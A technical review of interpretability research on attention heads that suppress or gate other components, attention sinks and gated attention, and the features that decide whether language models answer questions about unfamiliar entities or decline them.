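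Experiments on the name task support this reading. When McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' input to the negative heads with input from prompts containing three unrelated names, the heads no longer favoured "Mary". The difference between their attention to the correct name and to the first mention of the other name fell to 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10. The pair test by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, in which ablating an earlier head halved a suppressor's effect, is also consistent with this reading. The name movers thus control how strongly the negative heads act.

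L10H7 has some gating effect on L11H10, because once L10H7 has lowered a word's score, L11H10 has less of a prediction to respond to. Up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on the loss passes through this route.

Four other heads in the same task, which Wang and colleagues call S-inhibition heads, are a clearer example of gating. They attend to the second "John", and their output changes the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to "John" and copy "Mary" instead. The S-inhibition heads prevent a word from being copied, whereas L10H7 suppresses a word after another head has copied it.

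### Suppression in other models

A head can suppress copies without responding to another head's prediction. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a copy-suppressing head in small transformers trained to sort lists. The head works in parallel with the copying head, so it cannot read that head's output. It slightly raises the model's confidence in correct answers, whereas copy suppression in GPT-2 small raises entropy. Similar attention and output patterns alone therefore don't show that a head corrects earlier overconfidence.

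Heads that suppress copying can appear to favour the truth. When a prompt contradicts a fact that the model learned in training, some heads help the model to give the fact. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) concluded that these heads suppress copying in general rather than false claims in particular, because strengthening them can also inhibit correct facts. Amplifying them to make a model more truthful could therefore make it less likely to repeat accurate information from its prompt. The heads' behaviour also varied with the subject area, and more so in larger models.

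Training checkpoints show when suppression develops. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) followed three Pythia models as they learned the name task. Early in training, all three favored the wrong, repeated name ("John"). The 160-million-parameter model's accuracy at choosing between the two names was 31.7% at its lowest. A set of heads was already copying the repeated name, and replacing their outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name improved the logit difference by 0.80.

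They then identified the head whose replacement most weakened the correct preference in each fully trained model and traced it back through training. In the 160-million-parameter model, this was L8H9:

| Stage of training | Attention to the second "John" | Direct effect on the logit of "John" |
|---|---|---|
| Worst point (step 2,000) | 0.9% | −0.03 |
| 1,000 steps later | 84.9% | −1.34 |
| End of training | 93.4% | −6.22 |

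Transplanting only the trained head's weights into the early model raised the model's logit difference from −0.75 to +0.85, closing 35% of the gap to the fully trained model. The same procedure closed 68% of the gap in the 410-million-parameter model and 41% in the 1-billion-parameter model. Suppression by one head was therefore enough to reverse the early preference on many prompts, though other components also improved.

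McDougall and colleagues had proposed examining training checkpoints to test whether negative heads form in response to early copying. The order that Dahiya and Blondin found fits that idea, but it doesn't show that copying caused suppression. Unlike L10H7 and GPT-2 small's other negative name movers, which lower the correct name on this task, these heads lower the repeated, wrong one. Removing the suppressing head from the 160-million-parameter model at the end of training lowered its logit difference of 3.79 by 2.66, and its accuracy fell to 78%.

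Newer models can also suppress a particular word by weakening the attention head that retrieves it. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with "What is not the capital of Spain?" in Gemma 3, Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1 models. To answer the second question, a model has to avoid "Madrid" and name another city.

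In Gemma 3 12B, negation shifts the residual stream at the last token of the prompt in a similar direction whatever the question is about. Subtracting this direction restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. Later heads that normally help retrieve the answer also change where they attend. Head L31H13's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model avoided the original answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when the model repeated it. Restoring what such heads normally read from those words increased the preference for the original answer. The negation signal acts as a gate on a carrier, much as the S-inhibition heads do in GPT-2 small.

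Weakening retrieval is only part of how these models handle negation. Other heads support the general category of answer, and some feed-forward neurons promote favoured alternatives, such as "Paris". Yoon and colleagues tried strengthening each part in cases where Gemma had repeated the original answer. Removing everything the selected heads read from words like "Spain" left 94.9% of the answers unchanged, while doubling the effect of negation on the selected neurons left 58.6% unchanged. In these cases, promoting another answer therefore helped much more than suppressing the original one.

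## How attention heads are switched off

When negation weakens a retrieval head in Gemma 3, the attention that leaves words like "Spain" has to go to other tokens, because a head's attention weights always sum to one. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token, where their learned value vector is close to zero.

### Why softmax cannot attend to nothing

At position $i$, a head gives each position $j$ up to $i$ a score $s_{ij}$, and computes

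$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(s_{ik})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is what the head would write if it attended only to position $j$, and $o_i$ is what it actually writes. The attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. If four positions all score −10 because none is relevant, each gets a weight of 0.25, just as if all four had scored +10. The head then writes the average of four irrelevant vectors.

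A small value vector avoids this problem. Suppose the head's output would have norm 10 if all its attention went to tokens other than the first, and the first token's value vector is either zero or has norm 0.5 and is at right angles to that output.

| | Head on | Head off |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the first token | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Attention to all other tokens | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Output norm if the first value is zero | 8.0 | 0.50 |
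| Output norm if the first value has norm 0.5 | 8.0 | 0.69 |

If the first token's value vector is zero, reducing the other tokens' total attention from 0.80 to 0.05 shrinks the head's output to one sixteenth of its original size. The other tokens keep their relative shares of attention, so all their contributions shrink by the same factor. This happens when the first token's score rises by about 4.3 relative to the others, and any upstream unit that causes this rise is a gate on the head.

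A token that draws a large share of attention from many positions, whatever its meaning, is known as an attention sink.

### Neurons that move attention to the first token

Gurnee and colleagues looked for such gates in GPT-2 medium, using prompts that started with a beginning-of-text marker. For the median head, the marker's output had a norm 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens. This output is also the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about the text.

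A neuron can send a head's attention to the marker by pushing the head's query towards the marker's key, $k_{\text{first}}$. The researchers scored pairs of neurons and heads by

$$h = w_{\text{out}}^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top}\, k_{\text{first}}$$

where $w_{\text{out}}$ is the neuron's output vector scaled to length 1 and $W_Q$ is the matrix that turns the stream into the head's query. A positive score predicts that the neuron shrinks the head's output when it fires, and a negative score predicts that it strengthens it.

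They then tested neuron 4.3594, the highest-scoring layer-4 neuron for head L5H0. At randomly chosen tokens, they deleted the neuron's contribution to that head's input but left its contributions to the rest of the model intact. Where the neuron had been active, this deletion lowered the head's attention to the marker and raised the norm of the head's output. They give five more examples from later layers, three of which involve different layer-14 neurons acting on the same head.

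The test removes activations that occur on ordinary text, so it avoids forcing a neuron to unusual values. But it measures only the head's output, not how much the model's predictions depend on switching the head off. Like entropy neurons, these neurons can matter without directly affecting the logits. The 21 neurons that Gerstner and Schütze selected by their weights in OLMo-7B still need this kind of test.

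### Very large activations

The first token is special because it can attend only to itself. Its attention output therefore contains no mixture of other tokens' values, which, according to Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, contributes both to sinks and to the very large activations that often accompany them. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that in seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced such activations when placed first. It traces how they lead to a sink:

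1. With only itself to attend to, the first token goes through the same linear transformation in every prompt. This turns its stream towards a direction that one or two early feed-forward layers amplify enormously, to values in the thousands in a few dimensions.
2. The residual stream carries these values through the middle layers, whose own contributions to the same dimensions are typically hundreds of times smaller.
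3. The few huge values dominate the normalisation divisor, so everything else shrinks almost to zero and the result is nearly the same whatever the token was.
4. A nearly constant vector produces a nearly constant key. If a head's queries usually lie closer to this key than to ordinary keys, the head attends to the first token by default.
5. Near the end of the network, other layers write opposite values that cancel the large ones.

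Full stops and newlines can go through the same steps, because some early heads make them attend mostly to themselves. These enormous values appear on only a few tokens, unlike those described in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, which appear on nearly every token.

A constant input presumably also helps a head learn a value vector near zero. But sinks can form without very large activations. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch for the same study, the largest activation was 3,818 and the sink ratio, a measure of how widespread sinks are, was 46.0%. Adding a second normalisation to each block's output cut the largest activation to 520 but left the sink ratio at 44.7%. Replacing normalisation with a bounded function applied to each dimension separately cut the largest activation to 153, and the sink ratio rose to 61.0%. Neither change made the model worse at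 predicting text.

Head size mattered more. With 8 dimensions per head instead of 128, the sink ratio was only 4.1%, perhaps because 8 dimensions are too few to separate the sink's key from ordinary keys.

### Doing nothing or broadcasting

A head that attends to a sink might be switched off, or it might be reading something useful there. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) calls the first case an adaptive "no operation", because the head does nothing for some tokens and stays active for others. It calls the second case "broadcast", in which the head copies a substantial vector from the sink to many positions.

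The two differ in the sink's value vector $v_s$. Suppose that the sink gets at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the attention, the head's output has norm at most $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V$. The other tokens can then contribute at most $\varepsilon V$, so

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\delta = 0.5$ and $V = 10$, the norm of the sink's value is at most about 1.05. A head with a strong sink can therefore write almost nothing only if the sink's value is small.

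To test the do-nothing account causally, Fesser and colleagues trained a single attention head on sequences of 32 random vectors. For some positions the correct result was to leave the stream unchanged, and for the rest the head had to cancel it. The first position held a fixed token that the head could use as a sink. The trained head gave this token 99.29% of its attention when it should do nothing and 1.22% otherwise. The token's value had a norm of 0.063, against 7.872 for ordinary values. The researchers then changed either the sink's value or the attention to it:

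| Intervention | Task error | Output change where the head should do nothing | Output change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0 | 0 |
| Set the sink's value to zero | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Give the sink an ordinary value | 0.500 | 0.979 | 0.081 |
| Move attention from the sink to other tokens | 0.144 | 0.500 | 0.081 |

Giving the sink an ordinary value ruins the result even though the attention weights stay the same, so the head was inactive because of the sink's value. However, the task required this behaviour and the researchers supplied the sink, so the experiment shows that a head can learn this mechanism but not how common it is.

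Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in pretrained vision transformers. Most sinks in early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth as long as ordinary ones, and setting these to zero changed little. Sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length, and setting those to zero substantially changed the model's later representations. Replacing them with sink values from another image had a much smaller effect, so these sinks seem to add much the same vector to every image.

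Researchers have proposed other functions for sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) contrasts the view that a sink is a null position with the view that the model stores information there for later use. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* argues that sinks bias some heads towards nearby words. Another proposal is that sinks stop heads from mixing too much information across positions. This is compatible with the null view, since it gives a reason for a head to be inactive. The storage view conflicts with the null view because it requires the sink's value vector to contain information.

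### Giving each head a gate

If heads use sinks to switch themselves off, a model with a more direct off switch should need sinks less. Gated attention provides one by applying the built-in gate $Y \odot \sigma(XW)$ to each head's output $Y$, where $X$ is the normalised stream at the current position and each head has its own $W$. The gate can have one value per dimension of the head's output or a single value for the whole head. A gate value of 0.0625 shrinks the output to one sixteenth, as in the worked example, but leaves attention unchanged.

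Qiu and colleagues trained models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token, and varied the gate. The table shows the average attention to the first token, the largest activation averaged over layers, and perplexity (the exponential of the average loss; lower is better).

| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
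| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| One number per dimension of each head | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One number per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Limited to values from 0.5 to 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The two gates that nearly eliminated sinks can each close a particular head at a particular position. Every other gate lacks part of this ability. A gate shared across heads cannot close one head and leave another open. A gate on a value vector depends on the token being read, so it has the same setting for every position that reads that token. A fixed gate cannot respond to the input, and a gate that never falls below 0.5 cannot switch anything off. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* similarly found that, at 7 billion parameters, gates computed from the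 current stream removed sinks, while gates based only on position or on the token's embedding did not.

All the gates improved perplexity, including those that left large sinks, so removing sinks cannot be the only benefit. Qiu and colleagues attribute the gains to nonlinearity between the value and output matrices and to gates that are close to zero for much of the input. Extra parameters probably don't explain the gains. Gating each head with a single number added only 1.6 million parameters, while adding 400 million parameters elsewhere lowered perplexity only to 5.964.

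Gating helped most when Qiu and colleagues extended models beyond the text length used in training. Before the extension, two 1.7-billion-parameter models, one gated and one ungated, scored almost the same on a long-text benchmark at 32,000 tokens. After the extension to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suspect that attention sinks adapt poorly when the encoding of positions changes.

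Gates also change how a model trains, as Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, show. During training, every later position that attends to the first token sends a gradient, the signal used to adjust the weights, back to that token's value vector. If $\delta_t$ is the gradient at the head's output at position $t$, the total reaching the first value is

$$\nabla_{v_1} L = \sum_t a_{t1}\, g_t \odot \delta_t$$

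where $g_t$ is the gate, or 1 in an ungated model. A sink makes many of the weights $a_{t1}$ large, so gradients pile up on one token unless the gates shrink them.

Kim and colleagues trained models using the Pythia 410M architecture, with and without gates. The gradient at the first token's value was 25.4 times the average for other positions without gates and 5.7 times with them. With gates, the largest activation also fell from 320 to 67, and average attention to the first token fell from 8.4% to 1.3%. These results fit an earlier proposal that concentrated gradients cause the very large activations, but all three quantities fell together, so the comparison doesn't show which one causes the others.

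### Separating abstention from noise filtering

A gate on the values might help in two ways. It might let a head abstain, meaning that it writes nothing when no token is relevant, or it might filter noise out of the values that the head does read. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, gave each function its own mechanism. For abstention, Wang added a learned number $b$ for each head to the softmax:

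$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b) + \sum_{k \le i} \exp(s_{ik})}$$

This works like an extra token whose value vector is always zero. If $b = 0$ and four tokens all score −10, they now receive less than 0.02% of the attention combined, and the head outputs almost nothing. For filtering, Wang multiplied each value vector by a gate computed from that vector alone. A norm gate uses only the vector's length, while a projection gate uses a learned direction.

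Wang trained models of four sizes, with three runs of each version. The table shows, in nats, how much abstention lowered the loss and how much further each filter lowered it.

| Parameters | Abstention | Adding a norm gate | Adding a projection gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.0185 | −0.0008 | 0.0036 |
| 50 million | 0.0068 | 0.0030 | 0.0065 |
| 124 million | 0.0052 | 0.0036 | 0.0054 |
| 350 million | 0.0103 | 0.0084 | 0.0089 |

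Wang concludes that the benefit comes almost entirely from abstention in the smallest models and about equally from abstention and filtering in the largest. The growth of filtering is fairly consistent, but the abstention figure at 350 million parameters depends on one run, since the three gains were 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026. All these gains are small compared with the largest model's total loss of about 3.03.

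The two benefits partly overlap. At 124 million parameters, abstention alone gained 0.0052 and the projection gate alone gained 0.0091, but together they gained 0.0106, less than the sum of 0.0143. Wang calls the overlap small, but it is about a third of the combined gain.

Adding noise separates the functions more clearly. Wang added pieces of values from unrelated text to the shortest quarter of each head's value vectors. A moderate amount raised the loss of the 124-million-parameter baseline by 0.110. With abstention, the loss rose by only 0.021, and the head gave the corrupted values 20% of its attention instead of 36%. With the norm gate, the loss rose by 0.042 even though the corrupted values received 44% of the attention, so the gate must have removed some of the noise. With twice as much noise, the norm gate did worse than the baseline because the noise made the vectors long enough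 to pass through it.

### Why ungated models develop sinks

In Wang's models, the sink changed when a head had another way to switch off. At 124 million parameters, the baseline gave 6.0% of its attention to the first token and shrank that token's value vector to 0.42 times the usual length. With the extra zero-valued option, attention to the first token fell to 0.5% and its value vector returned to the usual length. With only the projection gate, the first token still received 7.1% of the attention and its value vector had the usual length, but the gate suppressed that value.

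The models moved their attention to the zero-valued option and predicted text slightly better, even though that option can't store or broadcast information. This is strong evidence that language models develop sinks largely because heads need a way to write nothing at some positions. In the smallest models, Wang also tried an extra first token with a learned value, which could have held information. It improved the loss by only 0.0025, within the variation between runs, compared with 0.0185 for the zero-valued option.

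The need to switch off attention heads seems to grow with model size. A zero-valued option, which a head can attend to without adding anything to its output, received 12% of all attention at 10 million parameters and 54% at 350 million. But the reduction in loss from adding this option shrank as models grew from 10 million to 124 million parameters, probably because larger models without it get better at producing a similar effect with an attention sink, a token that receives much of the attention but contributes little to the output.

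Heavy attention to the first token does not by itself show that a head is off, because some sinks have another function. When Fesser and colleagues trained vision transformers with gated attention, do-nothing sinks fell from 0.25 per image to none, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a language model with 20 billion parameters, every head has a zero-valued option, which Wang found receives between a third and a half of the attention. Six layers still give the first token 9% to 17% of their attention, and its value vector there is 1.1 to 2.9 times the usual length, so those heads are probably reading the token's content.

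## Features that switch between answering and saying "I don't know"

When asked about a person who hardly appears in its training data, a chat model may decline to answer or invent something plausible, an error called hallucination or confabulation. Switching off the attention heads that retrieve facts would not by itself make the model decline, because other components would still have to produce the refusal. One proposal is that those components are active by default and that features for familiar names switch them off.

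### The default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports evidence for such a default in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers used attribution graphs to compare the question "Which sport does Michael Jordan play?" with the same question about Michael Batkin, a name unknown to the model. They propose this circuit:

1. Features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant activate "can't answer" features, which promote the start of an apology.
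2. A person's name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name is familiar, features specific to that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features.
4. These inhibit the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, so the model gives an answer instead.

The "can't answer" features promote the default response, "I don't know." The "known answer" features act as a gate by suppressing them, which determines whether the model gives that response. Other features can promote an answer without help from the "known answer" features. On the Batkin question, features for sports were already promoting the names of sports, but the "can't answer" features outweighed them.

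On the Jordan question, the "can't answer" features were weaker or inactive, as the proposal predicts. The researchers then changed groups of features directly:

| Question | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | Activate the "known answer" features | The model names a sport, such as chess |
| Batkin | Inhibit the "unknown name" or "can't answer" features | The model names a sport |
| Jordan | Inhibit the "known answer" features | The model sometimes gives an uncertain word, such as "Hypothetical" |
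| Jordan | Activate the "unknown name" features | The model still doesn't decline |

The last result doesn't fit the simple version of the circuit. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' ordinary activity, so the features in the graphs are probably only part of the mechanism.

### Hallucination as mistaken suppression

The circuit suggests one way in which hallucinations arise. A name can be familiar enough to suppress the default even when the model lacks the fact that the question asks for. In this invented example, the "can't answer" features add 5 to the logit of an apology unless something suppresses them:

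| Name | Amount suppressed | Logit of the apology | Logit of the best sport | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0 | 5 | 3 | Declines |
| Familiar, facts known | 5 | 0 | 8 | Correct sport |
| Familiar, facts missing | 3 | 2 | 3 | Guess |

The sport's logit is the same in the first and last rows. In the last row, the model guesses only because the name has partly suppressed the default "I don't know" response.

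The researchers found a real case of this kind when they asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly. Inhibiting them made the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features much more active, and eventually the model declined to answer. When the question named a less prominent researcher, the model declined without any intervention.

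### Known- and unknown-entity features in Gemma 2

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Gemma 2, Google's family of open models. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the Wikidata database and had the base models, which have no chat training, complete statements such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They labeled an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. These labels are imperfect because a model can guess a fact correctly, or can have learned about an entity but get the few tested facts wrong.

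They then searched sparse autoencoders from every layer for features that separated the two groups at the last token of the name. If $f_j$ is the share of entities on which feature $j$ is active, its score as an unknown-entity feature is

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

Reversing the subtraction gives the feature's score as a known-entity feature. To find general features, they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four entity types. A feature that scored 0.6 on players, films and cities but 0.1 on songs would be ranked by the 0.1. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

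The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top known-entity feature fires on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the top unknown-entity feature fires on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of the model. They added a feature's direction to the residual stream at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's turn. The added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream vector. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B decline to answer almost every time. Adding the known-entity feature made it decline only slightly less often, although in one example this led the model to invent facts about a non-existent player. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B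 and Llama 3.1 8B.

In another test, editing the weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction made the model decline to answer much less often. This suggests that declining depends on this direction. But the edit applies at every layer and token, and it removes whatever any component writes along the direction, whether or not the feature is active.

Steering also affected how the model retrieved facts. Heads L18H5 and L20H3, which copy facts about an entity to the end of the prompt, attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced this attention even when the entity was known, and adding the known-entity direction increased it. The unknown-entity feature might therefore gate these heads, as well as making a refusal more likely.

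The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet their features changed the chat model's behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training reused a signal the base model already had.

### Testing the same features at ordinary values

A vector twice as long as the residual stream may trigger computations that the feature never affects on ordinary text. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) therefore re-tested the two Gemma 2 2B features at values that occur naturally.

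Che and Li first reproduced the original findings. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the known-entity feature separated the two groups of entities with a score of 0.874 and the unknown-entity feature with a score of 0.745. Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised the share of questions the model declined from 33.0% to 79.0%. Che and Li used a language model to classify the responses and checked its labels against human ones. Ferrando and colleagues' method, which looks for stock phrases, would have given 92.3% instead of 79.0%.

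The published steering moved the feature far outside its natural range. At the last token of the name, it raised the feature's median value from 4.8 to 117.8, while the highest value on 400 unedited questions was 31.7. Che and Li then set the feature to chosen values at that token alone:

| Value of the unknown-entity feature | Questions declined |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.0% |
| 15.5 (about the 95th percentile of natural values) | 38.5% |
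| 117.8 (the value reached by the published steering) | 49.0% |

The high natural value raised the rate of declining to answer by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). The extreme value raised it by 12 points, compared with 46 for the published method. The published method also edited the tokens after the name, which may account for much of its effect.

In a different test, the known-entity feature did not carry the information that makes Gemma answer more accurately when a question uses an entity's common name ("Battlefield Play4Free") instead of a rare one ("BFP4F"). Across 500 such pairs, the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points and also raised the feature's value. Copying the whole residual stream from the common name's last token into the question with the rare name recovered 10.6 points, so the information that improves the answer is present at that token. Copying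 only the feature's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points.

These small effects could mean that natural values are too weak to change any behaviour. To test this, Che and Li fitted a separate direction to prompts that told the model either to answer or to refuse. Setting the value along this direction to its average on the refusal prompts, at one layer and token, raised refusals by 29 points.

### Installation, removal and rescue

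Che and Li also measured how much of the natural difference between known and unknown entities each feature accounts for. They paired each question about a known entity with a matched question about an unknown one. Let $D_K$ and $D_U$ be the shares of known-entity and unknown-entity questions that the unedited model declines. The natural contrast is the difference between them:

$$\Delta = D_U - D_K$$

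Installation copies the feature's value from the unknown entity into the question about the known one. Removal copies the value the other way. These are denoising and noising, applied to one feature. If installation changes $D_K$ to $D_K^{+}$ and removal changes $D_U$ to $D_U^{-}$, each effect as a share of the contrast is

$$\text{installation} = \frac{D_K^{+} - D_K}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{removal} = \frac{D_U - D_U^{-}}{\Delta}$$

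For downstream rescue, the researchers edit an earlier layer so that the model declines unknown entities less often. They then restore the feature to its natural value while the earlier edit stays in place. If the model declines a share $D_E$ of these questions with the earlier edit alone and $D_R$ after the feature is back at its natural value, the fraction rescued is

$$\text{rescue} = \frac{D_R - D_E}{D_U - D_E}$$

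Rescue is therefore a fraction of the earlier edit's effect, while installation and removal are fractions of the natural contrast. Installation tests whether the feature is sufficient for the behaviour, and removal and rescue test whether the model uses it. Che and Li take the larger of the removal and rescue scores because each test can miss a real dependence, as noising and denoising can.

They applied these tests to the published features and to "dense" directions in Gemma and Llama. A dense direction is the average residual stream on unknown entities minus the average on known ones, so it can capture familiarity even if the model spreads it over many features. The Gemma results show how the fractions work:

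| Run on 148 matched pairs | Questions declined |
|---|---|
| Known entities, unedited | 45 |
| Known entities, direction installed | 56 |
| Unknown entities, unedited | 86 |
| Unknown entities, direction removed | 61 |
| Unknown entities, earlier layer edited | 64 |
| Unknown entities, earlier layer edited and direction restored | 66 |

The natural contrast is 41 questions. Installing the direction adds 11 refusals (0.27 of the contrast), and removing it eliminates 25 (0.61). The earlier edit eliminates 22 refusals, and restoring the direction brings back 2 of them, so the rescue is 0.09.

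| Representation | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not tested |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not tested |
| Dense direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Dense direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 grammatical agreement features, Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The two published features account for little of the contrast, and all four of their intervals include zero. But the intervals are wide, extending up to 0.34 for installing the unknown-entity feature and 0.39 for removing the known-entity feature. The data therefore rule out either feature alone controlling the decision, though either could still make a modest contribution.

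In Llama, installing the dense direction is nearly enough to reproduce the behaviour, but removing it has little effect. Other signals of unfamiliarity, perhaps at other tokens, seem to be enough to produce the behaviour without it, or later components may compensate for its loss. In Gemma, removing the dense direction has a larger effect than installing it, which suggests that it works together with something else.

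The interaction between the direction and the rest of the model is the removal effect minus the installation effect. In Gemma, removal lowers declining by 16.9 points and installation raises it by 7.4, so the interaction is +9.5. In Llama, removal lowers it by 3.0 points and installation raises it by 40.0, so the interaction is −37.0. Part of the interaction may arise because the outcome is all-or-nothing, so once one signal is strong enough to make the model decline, a second has no further effect.

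### A set of features that passes

The agreement features show that a sparse representation can score highly on all three tests. They help Pythia 70M, a very small model, choose between singular and plural verbs after nouns such as "nurse" and "nurses". Che and Li tested 147 features at six points in the network as one set, using nouns that earlier researchers had not used to find them. The natural contrast was 7.32 logits, and installation reproduced 0.95 of it. Random sets of the same size, matched for how often they fire, changed the logit difference by 0.28 to 0.65.

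The agreement test and the entity test are not directly comparable. The agreement test changes 147 features at several layers, uses pairs that differ only in grammatical number, and measures logits. The entity test changes one feature at one layer, compares different entities, and counts refusals.

The high scores also depend on how the researchers write the values into the model. For the scores in the table, they added the change in each feature's value along its output direction. The autoencoder may not return exactly the requested values when it reads the edited stream again. A second method searched for an edit that would make it return those values, and matched them far more precisely. However, installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56, while removal stayed high at 0.98. Later layers read the whole stream rather than the autoencoder's summary of it, so matching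 the feature values more closely can reproduce the behaviour less faithfully.

The effect of an edit also depends on where it is made. For the direction fitted to instructions to answer or refuse, replacing its value at one layer and token with its average on the answer prompts lowered refusals by 6 points, while deleting it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. So even when the removal score at the last token of a name is low, familiarity may still affect the model's output through other layers or tokens.

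### Detecting an unfamiliar name and acting on it

Other experiments on Gemma 2 2B also suggest that a single feature can identify unfamiliar names without controlling how the model responds to them. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) compared questions about real and invented entities. From layer 5 onwards, a linear classifier separated the two kinds of question perfectly. One feature in layer 22 was active for 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones, but amplifying it up to 50 times did not change how often the model declined to answer. One possible reason is that layer 22 comes after the heads that retrieve facts, which are in layers 18 and 20.

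Galeone and colleagues also built a refusal direction from the unembedding vectors of words such as "No" and "cannot". Its cosine with a detection direction built from words that typically open cautious or confident answers was only 0.12. They built another detection direction from the average difference between the model's activations on invented and real entities, but pushing along it made the model invent answers more often. Pushing along the word-based detection direction, rotated 15° towards the refusal direction, raised refusals from 13% to 60% on questions about plausible-sounding inventions such as the "Treaty of Valmora". The refusal direction directly raises the scores of refusal words, so this result shows how to produce a refusal more than how the model normally decides to refuse.

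Directions that draw on many dimensions can still work well for steering. In *Where Confabulation Lives* (2025), Ardoin, Cai and Wunder extracted a direction from Llama 3 8B's activations on questions about famous and invented entities. Steering the model one way along this direction reduced invented answers, and moderate steering left answers about known entities largely intact. A direction extracted from questions about celebrities also worked on most other topics, including proteins and legal cases.

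The direction seems to reflect more than whether a name is familiar. When Ardoin and colleagues trained their classifier on questions that require no facts about the entity, such as asking for the last letter of "Marie Curie", it performed near chance on the original questions. This is consistent with a distributed signal about whether the model can supply the fact. But the study tested behaviour only by steering, so it doesn't show how much the model relies on this direction without steering.

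### When answering is the default

Not every chat model declines to answer by default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 factual questions. Some were about obscure facts from before the model's training cutoff, so that a question could be difficult without being about recent events.

| Type of question | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
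|---|---|---|---|
| Well known, before the cutoff | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| After the cutoff | 95 | 147 | 246 |

Qwen declined only questions about events after its cutoff, usually with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". It got two thirds of the obscure questions wrong but never declined one. Kazei concludes that this model attempts an answer by default and declines only when a special signal is present.

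A search through 32,768 sparse autoencoder features fits this account. One feature that promotes the opening word "As" was active on every refusal and on 49% of wrong answers. The search found no comparable feature for wrong answers. It could have missed one, because it covered only one layer and used an autoencoder that came from the base model and captured about half of the variation in the activations.

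Adding the "As" feature's direction made a word that typically opens a refusal the most likely first word for all 30 wrong answers that Kazei tested. But only about a third of the responses were refusals, because the model often began with a phrase like "As of 2024" and then answered anyway. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its activations, produced refusals about as often, so the feature mainly promotes the opening word. Steering the model the opposite way along a related direction turned most refusals into wrong answers but left at least 93% of correct answers correct, so it changed whether the model attempted an answer without removing the facts it had learned.

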